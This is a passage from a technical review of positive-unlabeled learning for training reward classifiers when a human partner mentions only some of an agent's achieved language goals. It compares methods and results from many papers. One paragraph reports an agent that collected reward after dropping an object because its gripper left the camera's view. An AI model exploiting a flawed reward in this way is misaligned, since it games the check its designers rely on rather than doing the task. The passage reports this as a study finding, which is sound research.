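Another approach is to change the training loss so that the classifier needs no correction afterward. An ordinary loss averages the penalty on successes and the penalty on failures, weighted by π and 1 − π. The agent has no confirmed failures, but if it knows π, it knows the proportions of successes and failures among all the states. It can therefore estimate the failure term by treating every state as a failure, averaging the penalty, and subtracting the part that comes from successes.

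Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, write out the resulting unbiased risk, which earlier work had derived. With simpler letters it is

R = πA + C − πB.

- A is the average loss on mentioned pairs when the correct answer is taken to be "achieved".
- C is the average loss on all pairs when the correct answer is taken to be "not achieved". This wrongly penalises the classifier for accepting real successes.
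- B is the average loss on mentioned pairs when the correct answer is taken to be "not achieved". Subtracting πB removes the wrong penalty, provided that the mentioned successes resemble the unmentioned ones.

Suppose π = 0.1 and e = 0.2, and the loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one.

| Classifier | A | B | C | R on training data | Error on new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
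| Always correct | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Memorises the mentioned scenes and rejects the rest | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

The estimate matches the true error in the first three rows without using any confirmed failures. It fails in the last row because a large network can memorise the few scenes the partner mentioned. The network's estimated risk then falls below that of the correct classifier, although it does no better on new states than a classifier that rejects everything.

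The part C − πB stands for the loss on failures, which can't be negative. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace it with zero whenever it drops below zero:

R = πA + max(0, C − πB).

If this part falls below a set tolerance on a training batch, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising. One experiment used handwritten digits, with even digits as positives, 100 of them labeled, and 59,900 unlabeled images. Under the unbiased risk, the training loss went negative and the network did worse on test images than one trained on 100 positives and 50 confirmed negatives. The non-negative version did best of the three. On four larger tasks with 1,000 labeled positives, it beat training on positives and a limited number of confirmed negatives on three and matched it on the fourth.

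### The mentioned successes are missing from the unlabeled pool

C has to average over all states, including those where the partner mentioned the goal. Someone adapting the method to an agent like IMAGINE could easily average over only the unmentioned goals, because they look like the unlabeled data. But each mention removes a success from that group, so the share of successes left in it is π(1 − e)/(1 − πe), which is always smaller than π. This is also the share of false negatives under the complement rule.

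Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, call this mismatch internal label shift and found that researchers comparing such methods had generally overlooked it. If C comes from the leftover pile, subtracting πB removes too much. For a perfectly correct classifier, C − πB should be zero. With the leftover pile and π = 0.3, it is −0.04 when the partner mentions one success in five, −0.12 when she mentions half, and −0.26 when she mentions nine in ten. The non-negative rule would then treat a correct classifier as if it had memorised its data, and the reversed steps would lower its scores on the mentioned successes and raise them on everything else. The error grows as the partner mentions more of her successes, and Wang and colleagues likewise found that accuracy dropped as the number of labeled positives increased.

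They give two equivalent repairs. One changes the weights:

R = π(A − (1 − e)B) + (1 − πe)C′,

where C′ is the average loss over the leftover pile. The other puts the labeled positives back into the unlabeled batch and keeps the original formula. For a language agent the second is a small change. It stores every final state anyway, so it can draw the unlabeled batch at random from the whole memory without looking at what the partner said. It must not rebalance that batch.

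The table shows test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, for three losses. The two splits differ in which classes count as positive.

| Loss | Split 1, leftover pile | Split 1, repaired | Split 2, leftover pile | Split 2, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80.2 | 85.9 | 66.2 | 77.2 |
| Non-negative | 82.0 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| Dist-PU, a later method | 81.6 | 87.1 | 73.5 | 72.6 |

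Wang and colleagues conclude that the repair consistently helps. Their results include a few exceptions, such as Dist-PU on the second split, but the gains are large for the two losses described here.

They also criticise researchers for tuning these methods on validation data with confirmed negatives, which nobody would have in practice. Their replacement, proxy accuracy, needs only positives and unlabeled data. It is 2π times the share of mentioned pairs that the classifier accepts, plus the share of all pairs that it rejects, and on average it ranks classifiers in the same order as true accuracy. An agent could use it instead of IMAGINE's F1 score to decide when to stop training. But it would not protect against a selective partner. In the earlier example, the partner mentioned nine in ten large chairs and one in ten small ones. If π = 0.1, proxy accuracy is 1.10 for the classifier that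 accepts every chair and 1.13 for the one that accepts only large chairs, so the wrong classifier still scores higher.

### One mention rate for many goals

All of this assumes that e is correct for the goal in question. A single rate measured for the partner won't fit every goal, because people name a specific achievement far more often than a general one that follows from it. Suppose the agent assumes 0.2 for all goals, but the partner mentions "grasp red chair" 60% of the time it is true and "grasp any furniture" 5% of the time. Without rebalancing, the classifier's outputs on a red chair would be as follows.

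| Goal | True mention rate | Raw output | Divided by 0.2 | Reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasp red chair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3, capped at 1 | yes |
| grasp any furniture | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |

The correction multiplies the score for "grasp any furniture" by five but leaves it at half the threshold. In general, a goal stays unrewarded whenever its true mention rate is less than half the assumed rate, even though the agent still occasionally hears it mentioned.

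The first row also has a problem, though a less obvious one. Any raw output above 0.1 now earns the reward, and for "grasp red chair" the output reaches 0.1 when a state has a one-in-six chance of being a success. The agent could therefore be rewarded for holding something that only resembles a red chair.

The agent can notice a rate set too low more easily than one set too high. Elkan and Noto proved that the raw output can't exceed the true rate e, so if a red chair gets a corrected score of 3, the agent can tell that its assumed rate is too low. A corrected score of 0.25 could simply belong to an unlikely success, so the agent can't tell from it that the rate is too high. Assuming a very low rate for every goal would fix the error for "grasp any furniture", but at 0.05 the agent would accept a state as a red chair on a 4% chance.

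Estimating a separate rate for each goal would fix both rows in principle, but the goals that need the largest correction have the fewest mentions to estimate it from. If the agent ended a quarter of IMAGINE's 240 held-out episodes holding furniture, the partner would say "grasp any furniture" about three times.

### Mention rates that depend on the state

Even a correct rate for each goal is an average over states. For the partner who prefers large chairs, the average is 0.5, and dividing by it gives 1.8 for large chairs and 0.2 for small ones, so small chairs still go unrewarded.

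*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* replaces the constant rate with one that varies by example, like the e(g, s) of a human partner, and calls it a propensity score. Each mention then stands for 1/e achievements of the same kind. If the partner mentions one small chair in ten, after 100 small chairs the agent has 10 mentions and 90 silences. Each silence counts as a failure, and each mention counts as ten successes and cancels nine failures, which leaves 100 successes and no failures. The paper also proposes a way to learn the propensity scores from the data, and reports better classifiers than with a constant rate when the labels are biased.

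Learning the scores is only possible with extra assumptions, because the agent never observes the propensity by itself. What it can estimate from the labels is a product:

P(L = 1 | s) = e(s) × P(y = 1 | s).

If this product is 0.1 for "grasp any furniture" when the hand holds a lamp, the partner may think of all lamps as furniture but say so only one time in ten. Or she may count only one lamp in ten as furniture, the big floor-standing ones, and always say so, but the agent's sensors don't record what distinguishes those lamps. The labels would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which is true.

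In Playground, the final state determines whether a goal is true, and a precise partner never mentions a false one. So if she has any chance of mentioning a goal in a given kind of state, that kind of state is a success for the goal. With unlimited data, the agent could ignore the propensities and set its threshold on the predicted mention probability just above zero. I expect this to fail in practice for goals with very low mention rates, because a network that outputs 0.03 for some failures can't reliably separate them from successes at 0.05. A partner who occasionally makes a mistake would break the rule altogether. The rule also doesn't help with states the partner never comments on, such as small chairs if she only ever mentions large ones.

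Estimating π requires another assumption. Mielniczuk and colleagues describe the most common one, which is that the distribution of failures is not a mixture containing the distribution of successes. Roughly, some successes must look unlike any failure. That seems safe for a goal like holding a chair, but less so for one like "go top left", where successes and near misses can end in almost the same place.

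Two later papers take different approaches. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about checking whether the positives in a data set are labeled at a constant rate. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticizes current methods for either estimating propensity scores or assuming too much about the labeling. It instead adjusts the classifier's threshold under a different assumption about how the labels arise.

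### An achievement rate that changes as the agent learns

As the agent improves, π, the share of stored episodes that satisfy the goal, rises. If the agent trains with the unbiased risk but keeps an old estimate π̂, its trained output on a clear success is min(π̂/π, 1). For example, if it estimates 10% for "grasp any living_thing" early on and the true share later reaches 41%, the output falls to 0.24 and the reward disappears, as it did with rebalancing.

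Setting π̂ too high makes the classifier less likely to miss successes but more lenient. At π̂ = 0.5, it rewards every unmistakable success and any other state whose chance of being a success is above the goal's average. If a goal is achieved 1% of the time, a state with a 2% chance of being a success could earn the reward.

Kiryo and colleagues tested the non-negative risk with π̂ between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. Underestimates generally hurt more than overestimates, and a slightly high value sometimes worked best, such as 1.2 times the true value on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a higher value moves the method further from the unbiased risk and so makes it less prone to memorising. But a learning agent's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four or more, far outside the range they tested.

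If e is constant, the agent can track π as it learns by dividing the fraction of recent episodes that drew a mention by e. This fails if the partner stops commenting on familiar achievements. If the agent's success rate π rises from 10% to 70% while her mention rate e falls from 20% to 3%, the agent hears the sentence after about 2% of episodes both before and after, and would conclude that it hasn't improved.

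Mielniczuk and colleagues propose a way to estimate the rate of positives after it has shifted, as when a disease affects 20% of patients before an epidemic and 80% during it. They subtract the known positives from the old data in proportion to the old rate π, which leaves an estimated distribution of the negatives. They do the same to the new data for each candidate rate and pick the candidate for which the two distributions match. The method needs the old rate but no labels for the new data, and it assumes that positives and negatives each look the same before and after, with only their proportions changing. That is plausible for patients, but an agent's failures change as it learns. When the goal is "grasp any chair", early failures end with an empty hand in a random spot, and later ones end with the hand closed on the sofa next to the chair. The successes may change as well, for instance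 if the agent first learns to pick up chairs near its starting point.

### Robots that learned rewards from positives and unlabeled data

Two projects at DeepMind used positive-unlabeled losses for learned rewards, and both set the achievement rate by hand. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) started from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's states from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for states classified as the expert's. This works while the agent performs poorly. Once the agent starts to succeed, its successes are still labeled as failures, just as unmentioned goals are under the complement rule, and the classifier has to rely on irrelevant differences to separate the two groups. Xu and Denil therefore treated the agent's experience as unlabeled and used the non-negative risk.

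They tested it on a simulated walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another, with 50 expert recordings for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Each result averages five runs. All methods came close to the expert on walking. On lifting, their method nearly matched the expert and learned faster than the ordinary version, even though the ordinary version used heavy data augmentation. On stacking, it fell short of the expert but did much better than the ordinary version, whose classifier began to overfit at 10 million steps. Tests on lifting show that the ordinary version did worse because its classifier gradually stopped recognising expert successes it hadn't trained on, while the new classifier continued to recognise all of them.

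In their second setting, the positives were states with known rewards, and the classifier learned to identify states where a separate reward model was reliable. The agent received the predicted reward only if the classifier's score was above 0.5. On the lifting task, this was the only method to match training on the true reward. False positives were the main danger here. Without the classifier, one agent collected reward after dropping the object, because its gripper had moved out of the camera's view.

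Xu and Denil acknowledge that π, the assumed proportion of positives in the unlabeled data, should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The classifier labeled every recording a failure at lower values and a success at higher ones. Xu and Denil describe the loss as encouraging a certain proportion of the unlabeled data to be classified as positive, while the network's inductive biases determine which examples those are. A classifier for a language goal such as "grasp any furniture" could therefore reach the right proportion by accepting the wrong objects.

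Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the same idea to stored data, so the robot never practised during training. Their method, ORIL, learns a reward function from a few demonstrations and many unlabeled episodes, uses it to score all the episodes, and trains a policy on the scored data. They had 8,000 episodes for each of four tasks with a simulated arm, about 25% of them successful. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, which gave between 161 and 298 demonstrations per task. The table gives average returns over three runs for two of the tasks.

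| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations | 181 ± 5 | 129 ± 7 |
| Imitate all episodes | 103 ± 2 | 210 ± 12 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the rest, no reward model | 58 ± 10 | 208 ± 5 |
| Learned reward, unlabeled episodes as failures | 173 ± 13 | 232 ± 8 |
| Learned reward, positive-unlabeled loss | 214 ± 13 | 257 ± 7 |
| True reward | 312 ± 9 | 300 ± 3 |

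Replacing the failure labels with the positive-unlabeled loss raised returns by about a quarter on one task and a tenth on the other. A different remedy, which stops the classifier from using opening frames to tell demonstrations apart, did slightly better on sliding (224) but much worse on stacking (178).

Żołna and colleagues fixed π at 0.5, about twice the share of successful episodes. The method evidently worked despite this overestimate, which fits the finding that overestimates do less harm than underestimates. In another experiment, on four simulated control tasks, they doubled the data with episodes from poor policies but kept π at 0.5. The added episodes must have lowered the true share of successes further. Performance held steady or improved on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the others, though the poor data may have hurt in other ways.

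Their data happens to resemble what a very quiet partner would produce by confirming one success in sixteen at random, but their positives were whole demonstrations, including the frames before anything had happened. Xu and Denil's positives were demonstrations or states with known rewards. Neither project had a partner who named some true sentences and skipped others. Both also learned one task at a time, so a single hand-tuned π was enough, while an agent in Playground would need a value for each of its 192 training goals. A random draw from the successful episodes also satisfies the constant-rate assumption by construction, which a person's choice of words would not.

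### One confirmed label per example

The supervised problem most like learning from a partner's single sentence is image tagging with one label per photo. Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, train classifiers on photos that contain several kinds of object but have only one confirmed label each and no confirmed absences. The red-chair episode has the same structure, with a final state in place of the photo and goals in place of the labels. The obvious baseline assumes that every other label is absent, which is equivalent to the complement rule.

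Their main idea is to constrain the average number of labels the classifier predicts per image, and they report that this sometimes performs nearly as well as training on full labels. A partner who picks one of the five red-chair sentences at random gives each a mention rate of 0.2, so the raw outputs add up to 1. If the designer knows that an episode of this kind makes five sentences true, the constraint pushes the total towards 5. The designer then needs a single number instead of a separate rate for each sentence. But the designer has to know or estimate that number, and it would rise as the agent went from ending most episodes empty-handed to always holding something. The constraint also doesn't determine which outputs go up. If the partner strongly prefers "grasp red chair", the classifier might raise the score of some other frequently mentioned sentence before it raised "grasp any furniture".

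Recent work on language-conditioned robots has mostly dealt with false negatives in other ways. *PRTS* (2026) trains a robot model by pulling together the codes of actions and the instructions they serve, and treats all samples with the same instruction as positives for one another. This removes false negatives between identical instructions, but the other instructions in the batch still serve as negatives, even if some of them are true. *ReWiND* borrows instructions from other recordings and sets the progress to zero, as Liang and colleagues do. The method of Kondoh and colleagues is the closest to positive-unlabeled learning. It leaves some mismatched pairs unlabeled, but it learns from complete demonstrations. Nobody appears to have trained a reward function for language goals with a positive-unlabeled loss on a partner's incomplete descriptions.

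## Removing suspect negatives and filling in unmentioned goals

Positive-unlabeled losses correct for false negatives on average but don't show which labels are wrong. An agent could instead look for the wrong labels and drop them or change them to successes. To do this, it needs other evidence of what the partner left out, which can come from its own classifier, the meaning of the sentences, a pretrained model or the partner.

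### Discarding the highest-scoring negatives

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, used the classifier's own scores. Their method, AGILE, trains a reward model and a policy together. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, picking up and dropping coloured shapes. The main task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model takes an instruction and a picture of the grid, and the agent earns a reward at every step where the model's output is above 0.5. The model trains as follows:

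1. The positives come from a fixed collection of instructions, each paired with a picture of the finished result.
2. The agent practises an instruction and stores the states it passes through, paired with that instruction. These pairs are the candidate negatives.
3. The reward model scores a batch of candidates, and the algorithm ranks them by score.
4. The algorithm discards the top 1 − ρ share as possible successes and keeps the remaining share ρ.
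5. The model trains on equal numbers of positives and remaining negatives.

Step 4 guards against training on the agent's own successes as if they were failures, which spoils the reward model. Xu and Denil later had this problem with their robot arm.

The best setting was ρ = 25%, which discards three-quarters of the agent's states. The agent then succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, averaged over five runs, compared with 99.9% for an agent that had the true reward and an extra training signal. With larger values of ρ, agents learned faster at first, but their performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million of the 500 million steps.

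A quarter seems very little to keep, but it fits the task. A skilled agent needs about eight steps to fetch a block and put it down in the right place. Episodes last 30 steps and the agent earns a reward for each one it spends in a finished state, so it would spend about 22 of them, or 73%, in states that satisfy the instruction. (The published pseudocode doesn't quite match the rule. At ρ = 25% it draws about 171 candidates, which would leave 43 negatives instead of the intended 128.)

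The filter changed which errors the reward model made. False negatives stayed below 3%, while false positives were between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early false positives helped, because the agent got some reward before it could do the task properly. But if ρ was too large, the reward model made more and more false positives.

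### What carries over to a partner who omits things

AGILE's false negatives arise because the agent did what it was told, whereas IMAGINE's arise because the partner left something out. AGILE's positives come from a program that generates finished states of every kind, while a partner confirms only the successes she chooses to mention.

But the filter works whenever wrong labels score higher than right ones, regardless of why the labels are wrong. This holds when the mention rate is constant, because a held chair that scores only 0.2 still scores higher than every real failure.

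Suppose the agent held a chair at the end of 100 of its 1,000 stored episodes, and the partner said "grasp any chair" after 20 of them. The other 980 episodes are negatives, and 80 of those are false. If the batch keeps these proportions, the filter has the following effect.

| Share of negatives discarded | False negatives left | Real failures lost | Output on a held chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 0.20 |
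| 4% | 41 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8% | 2 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0 | 116 | 1.00 |

Discarding too few suspect negatives leaves the goal without a reward, but discarding too many also removes real failures, probably the most useful ones, such as episodes that ended with the hand on a sofa.

The right share to discard is the proportion of false negatives among the negatives, which depends on the mention rate and the achievement rate, as in the resampling formula. For the skilled Playground agent and a partner with a mention rate of 0.2, it is about 36% for "grasp any living_thing" and under 1% for "grasp red chair". A single ρ worked in GridLU because every instruction takes a similar number of steps. In Playground, the agent would have to rank the negatives for each goal separately and discard a different share for each.

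### Avoiding the agent's successes

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, began by measuring how much harm the agent's mislabelled successes do. They used BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their agent learned by adversarial imitation, like Xu and Denil's, but received the classifier's reward only at the end of an attempt. They used the true reward to remove the agent's successes from the negatives, without showing that reward to the agent. This is only a diagnosis, because an agent with the true reward wouldn't need a classifier.

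Their remedy needs no true reward and has two parts:

- **Swapped instructions.** The classifier still sees the agent's attempts as negatives, but each comes with a different instruction, drawn at random. An agent that went to the yellow key as told now supplies a correct negative for "go to the red ball".
- **A detector for unfinished attempts.** Swapped instructions teach the classifier little about attempts that almost succeed. A second classifier therefore learns to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut off before the end, both with their original instructions. The agent's reward is the average of the rewards from both classifiers.

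The table gives success rates (%) averaged over three runs. The full sets contained between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations.

| Method | Go to an object, 1/64 of the set | Pick up an object by location, 1/64 | Put one object next to another, 1/64 | Put one object next to another, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations directly | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 | 99.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial imitation | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 | 94.9 |
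| The same, with the agent's successes removed | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 | 97.4 |
| Swapped instructions and detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

Removing the false negatives nearly solved the first two tasks with very few demonstrations, which is strong evidence that they were the main obstacle there. On the third task, the agent reached only 66.7% after they were removed, so something else was also limiting it. Filling in unmentioned goals with the detector worked better on that task than filtering, probably because the detector adds information that filtering doesn't. With swapped instructions alone, the agent reached 91.4%.

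Swapped instructions, which LOReL also uses, carry the same risk of being true of the attempt. Żołna and colleagues could assume that a random instruction would be false of an attempt, because going to the yellow key rarely satisfies any other instruction. In Playground, however, "grasp red chair" could easily be replaced by "grasp any furniture", which grasping a red chair also satisfies.

The detector would also need to change for Playground. BabyAI demonstrations end when the task is done, so any shortened version is unfinished. But a Playground agent may grasp the chair halfway through an episode and hold it until the end. Cutting off the last few steps would then produce a new false negative, unless the agent could identify when the goal first became true.

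### Large losses in photo labelling

Photo classifiers trained on incomplete labels face the partner's kind of omission more directly. In *Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the complement rule to photos, keeping one random correct label per photo and marking every other label as absent. They then tracked the loss on each label during training. On MS COCO, the loss peaked later than the first pass through the data for 82.7% of the false negatives, compared with 17.4% of the true negatives. The network first learns the general pattern, which contradicts the wrong labels, and only later memorises those labels.

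Their remedy uses this delay. It trains normally for one pass, then ignores the unconfirmed labels with the largest losses, and ignores a slightly larger share after each pass. The loss on a negative is −ln(1 − p), where p is the classifier's output, so the negatives with the highest scores have the largest losses. The method therefore ranks negatives as AGILE does, but adds a schedule. Two variants instead treat the suspect labels as positives, either for the current step or permanently.

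With one label per photo, the network's mean average precision on COCO was 64.1 when it kept all the negatives, 71.0 when it ignored the large losses, and 78.0 with complete labels. Ignoring the suspect negatives thus closed about half of the gap caused by missing labels. Two variants that turned them into positives worked about as well, scoring 70.5 and 70.7. The gain was much smaller on a bird dataset where the labels were attributes of each bird. The best of the three variants raised the score there from 19.1 to 20.4, while complete labels gave 32.9. That dataset may be closer to Playground, where a single object also makes several descriptions true.

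Kim and colleagues also found that the share of suspects that were false negatives fell during training, because the network began to memorise the wrong labels. Correcting too many labels turned real negatives into false positives and lowered the score.

Medical image researchers have used the same idea. *Long-tailed multi-label classification with noisy label of thoracic diseases from chest X-ray* (2023) assumes that its automatic labelling tool is reliable when it reports a disease but less so when it reports none, so it drops or flips only the negatives with the largest losses. A partner who describes goals accurately but leaves some out also produces mostly false negatives.

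An agent would have trouble with the warm-up schedule because it learns its sentences at different times. When the partner first says "grasp any lamp", the classifier may already have memorised the wrong labels for "grasp any chair", so each goal would need its own warm-up.

### Successes that the classifier already scores low

All these filters rely on the classifier they are supposed to correct. If the classifier gives a real success a score near zero, the loss on the false label is tiny, so the filter keeps the label. Further training then pushes the score lower.

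A success can safely score low as long as real failures score lower, as with the held chairs at 0.2. The filter fails when some failures score higher than successes. Suppose the partner often mentions large chairs and rarely mentions small ones. A large sofa may then resemble the confirmed successes more than a small chair does, so the filter throws out the sofa, a correct negative, and keeps the small chair, a wrong one. Both mistakes teach the classifier that "grasp any chair" means grasping something large.

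*Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested photo classifiers on selective labels of this kind. One setting kept only the label covering the largest area of each photo. The next table compares how much of the gap between incomplete and complete labels the large-loss filter closed in each study.

| Label kept for each photo | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| One at random (Kim and colleagues) | 80% | 50% |
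| The largest (Jin and colleagues) | 44% | 17% |

The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that filters lose much of their value when the omissions follow a pattern. Jin and colleagues also found that the unlabelled examples of a category tend to look different from the labelled ones, as with handbags, so a classifier trained on the labelled examples ranks the unlabelled ones low.

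Their own method builds a second kind of typical example for each category. The network picks its most likely unlabelled category for each photo, a separate image-and-text model called CLIP checks the choice, and the method averages the surviving examples into a new reference for that category. It scored 58.4 on COCO, compared with 51.6 for the filter and 79.2 for complete labels. Only 16.8% of the categories that the new references added were in the photo, compared with 1.5% for random picks. Because most of the added categories are wrong, the method raises their training targets but doesn't count them as confirmed positives.

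### Filling in what a description implies

The agent can also infer missing successes from the meaning of what the partner did say. With general rules like Reiter's, "you grasp red chair" implies the other four red-chair sentences. This needs no classifier, so it avoids the problem of low scores.

Completion works only from the specific to the general. "Grasp any furniture" implies none of the other four sentences, because the furniture could have been a blue sofa. If the partner picks one of the five sentences at random each time, completion changes the mention rates as follows.

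| Goal | Sentences that confirm it | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasp red chair | only itself | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| grasp any chair | itself, red chair | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| grasp red furniture | itself, red chair | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| grasp any red thing | itself, red chair, red furniture | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| grasp any furniture | itself, red chair, any chair, red furniture | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without rebalancing, the two broadest goals would now pass the 0.5 threshold and earn a reward, while the other three would not. On average, completion recovers 1.4 of the four missing sentences.

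Human partners would probably do better than this random one, because they tend to be specific. All the LOReL commands about opening a drawer imply "open the drawer", so completion would raise that command's mention rate from 13% to 100% in that sample.

Inference from the partner's sentence can't recover a fact that the sentence doesn't bear on. You can't tell where the hand stopped from the fact that it grasped a red chair, so "go top left" stays missing if the partner omits it. Some facts follow from how the world works. In LE2, the arm can lift the magnet only with the magnetic stick, so "the magnet is in the top right area" implies that the arm has picked up the stick. Someone who knows the simulator could supply that rule, but a dictionary wouldn't.

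A designer can write the rules for a small grammar like Playground's. For open-ended language, a pretrained language model could judge whether one sentence implies another. It would need to judge each of the roughly 37,000 ordered pairs of the 192 training goals only once, which would take less computation than checking every episode.

A wrong rule would cause a false positive every time it applied. For the partner who counts only big floor-standing lamps as furniture, a rule that every lamp is furniture would add a false "grasp any furniture" whenever the agent held a small lamp. The filters and the positive-unlabeled losses both assume that positives are correct, so neither would remove the false label.

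### Asking a pretrained model what happened

A model that can see the episode could fill in facts that the partner's words don't imply, such as the final zone. The hindsight method of Xu and colleagues does part of this. It relabels a group of eight attempts whenever at least two of them fail. This takes nine queries, one to write the new instruction and one per attempt to judge it against that instruction.

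Several precautions keep the model from reporting successes that did not happen. The prompt lists the objects in the scene and instructs the model to answer "Nothing" unless the gripper visibly touched something. The model can also answer "unsure" to the second query. Removing any of these precautions made learning less efficient, and without the "Nothing" option, attempts in which the robot sat idle were wrongly labeled as successes. A model with 30 billion parameters kept most of the benefit of one with 235 billion, so the method may not need the largest models.

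This would not give a Playground agent complete labels, because the prompt limits the output to one instruction of under 20 words, with short, generic names for objects. For the red chair, the model might well produce "pick up the chair", the kind of partial description that caused the problem. The second query is more promising, since it can be used to check any sentence. Running it on all 180 or so known goals after each of 100,000 episodes would take about 18 million queries. Checking only the five unmentioned goals that the agent's classifier scored highest would take 500,000, but would again miss successes that the classifier ranks low.

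Models can also favor the most noticeable thing, as the partner does. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that image-text matching models tend to focus on the most iconic object in a photo. On COCO, one such model reached a mean average precision of 36.9%, below the 65.8% that its accuracy on the single best label suggested.

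Part of the reason is that these models divide a total probability of 1 among the candidate labels. If the five red-chair sentences fitted a picture equally well, each would get 0.2, just as if a partner had named one at random. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label avoids this competition. The paper's own remedy exploits the bias by showing the model one part of the image at a time, because the most iconic object in that part may be one the model would otherwise miss.

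Yes-or-no questions have the opposite weakness. *VLAW* (2026) used a small vision-language model to judge whether a robot had succeeded and found that it answered "yes" too often. The paper therefore counted a success only when the model's probability for "yes" was above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled recordings. A stricter threshold will usually also reject some real successes, so the agent should leave a rejected goal unlabelled instead of recording a failure.

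*AgentHER* (2026) uses a second model to guard against false positives. GPT-4o-mini relabels failed attempts by language-model agents, writing for each one a request that it would have satisfied. Qwen2.5-72B then independently checks whether the attempt satisfies the request, and must reject the match unless the record clearly supports every part. The check at least doubles the number of queries, and two models trained on similar data may still make the same mistake.

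False positives can do more harm than the missing rewards they replace. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives from simulated reward models harmed agents more than having no instruction reward. But the agent with no instruction reward still had a reward for exploring. An agent in Playground has no other reward for its goals, so missing rewards may matter more there than this comparison suggests.

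Even if every label is correct, an agent still needs an efficient way to learn from so many of them. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, trained agents in a game with 512 goals, where one state can satisfy many goals and a program checks each of them exactly. Their method updates a network for all the goals in a single pass. Replaying every step once for each goal was 264 times slower. Their method was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, but it needs a fixed list of goals, and an agent that keeps discovering new sentences doesn't have one.

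### Asking the partner about doubtful goals

The agent could ask the partner questions, and each answer would be a label she would not otherwise have given. After "you grasp any furniture", it could ask whether it had grasped a chair and whether it had grasped something red. The hand holds one object at a time, so two yes answers would confirm all four missing sentences. A "no" would be just as useful, because it would give the agent a confirmed failure, like the negative descriptions that IMAGINE's partner supplied in two of the test conditions. The agent could show her a picture of the stored scene, so she wouldn't need to watch every episode.

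If the agent asks about the goals its classifier finds most doubtful, it corrects many labels quickly but never asks about successes that score near zero. Random questions can reach those successes, and they also show how often the partner leaves out a goal the agent achieved. In the earlier example, the agent heard "grasp any chair" after 2% of its episodes and could not tell whether it achieved the goal 10% or 40% of the time. If it asks about 100 randomly chosen episodes in which the partner didn't mention the goal, it should get about 8 yeses in the first case and 39 in the second, which is enough to tell them apart. At five seconds a question, this takes about eight minutes. Doing it for all 192 training goals would take about 27 hours, and the agent would have to repeat some of it as its skills and the partner's habits changed.

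Random questions are also more vulnerable to careless answers. Suppose the partner wrongly says yes to 5% of questions about goals the agent did not achieve. Over 100 questions, she would give about two correct yeses and five wrong ones if 2% of the scenes she sees are successes, but 50 correct yeses and two or three wrong ones if half are. The agent could use random questions to estimate the mention rate, after allowing for mistaken answers, and add successes to its training data only from questions where a yes was fairly likely. No experiment with LE2, IMAGINE or a later autotelic agent appears to have tried this with a human partner, so the error rate and the number of questions people would tolerate are unknown.

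## What missed rewards do to the policy and to exploration

None of these corrections catches every false negative, so some real successes will still earn no reward. If the classifier misses a random fifth of successes, the agent learns the same behaviour more slowly, but if it always misses the same fifth, the agent may learn a different behaviour.

### Random misses

Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the classifier rewards a success. Suppose d is the same for every success and episodes have a fixed length. A policy that succeeds with probability s then has an expected reward of d × s instead of s. Multiplying every policy's reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so missed rewards would not hurt an agent with unlimited practice.

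When practice is limited, missed rewards matter because they delay the agent's first reward. If an untrained agent succeeds by accident in 1% of episodes, its first success takes 100 episodes on average. If only 20% of successes are detected, its first rewarded success takes an average of 1/(0.01 × 0.2) = 500 episodes. About 37% of agents would still have no reward after 500 episodes, and 10% would have none after 1,150.

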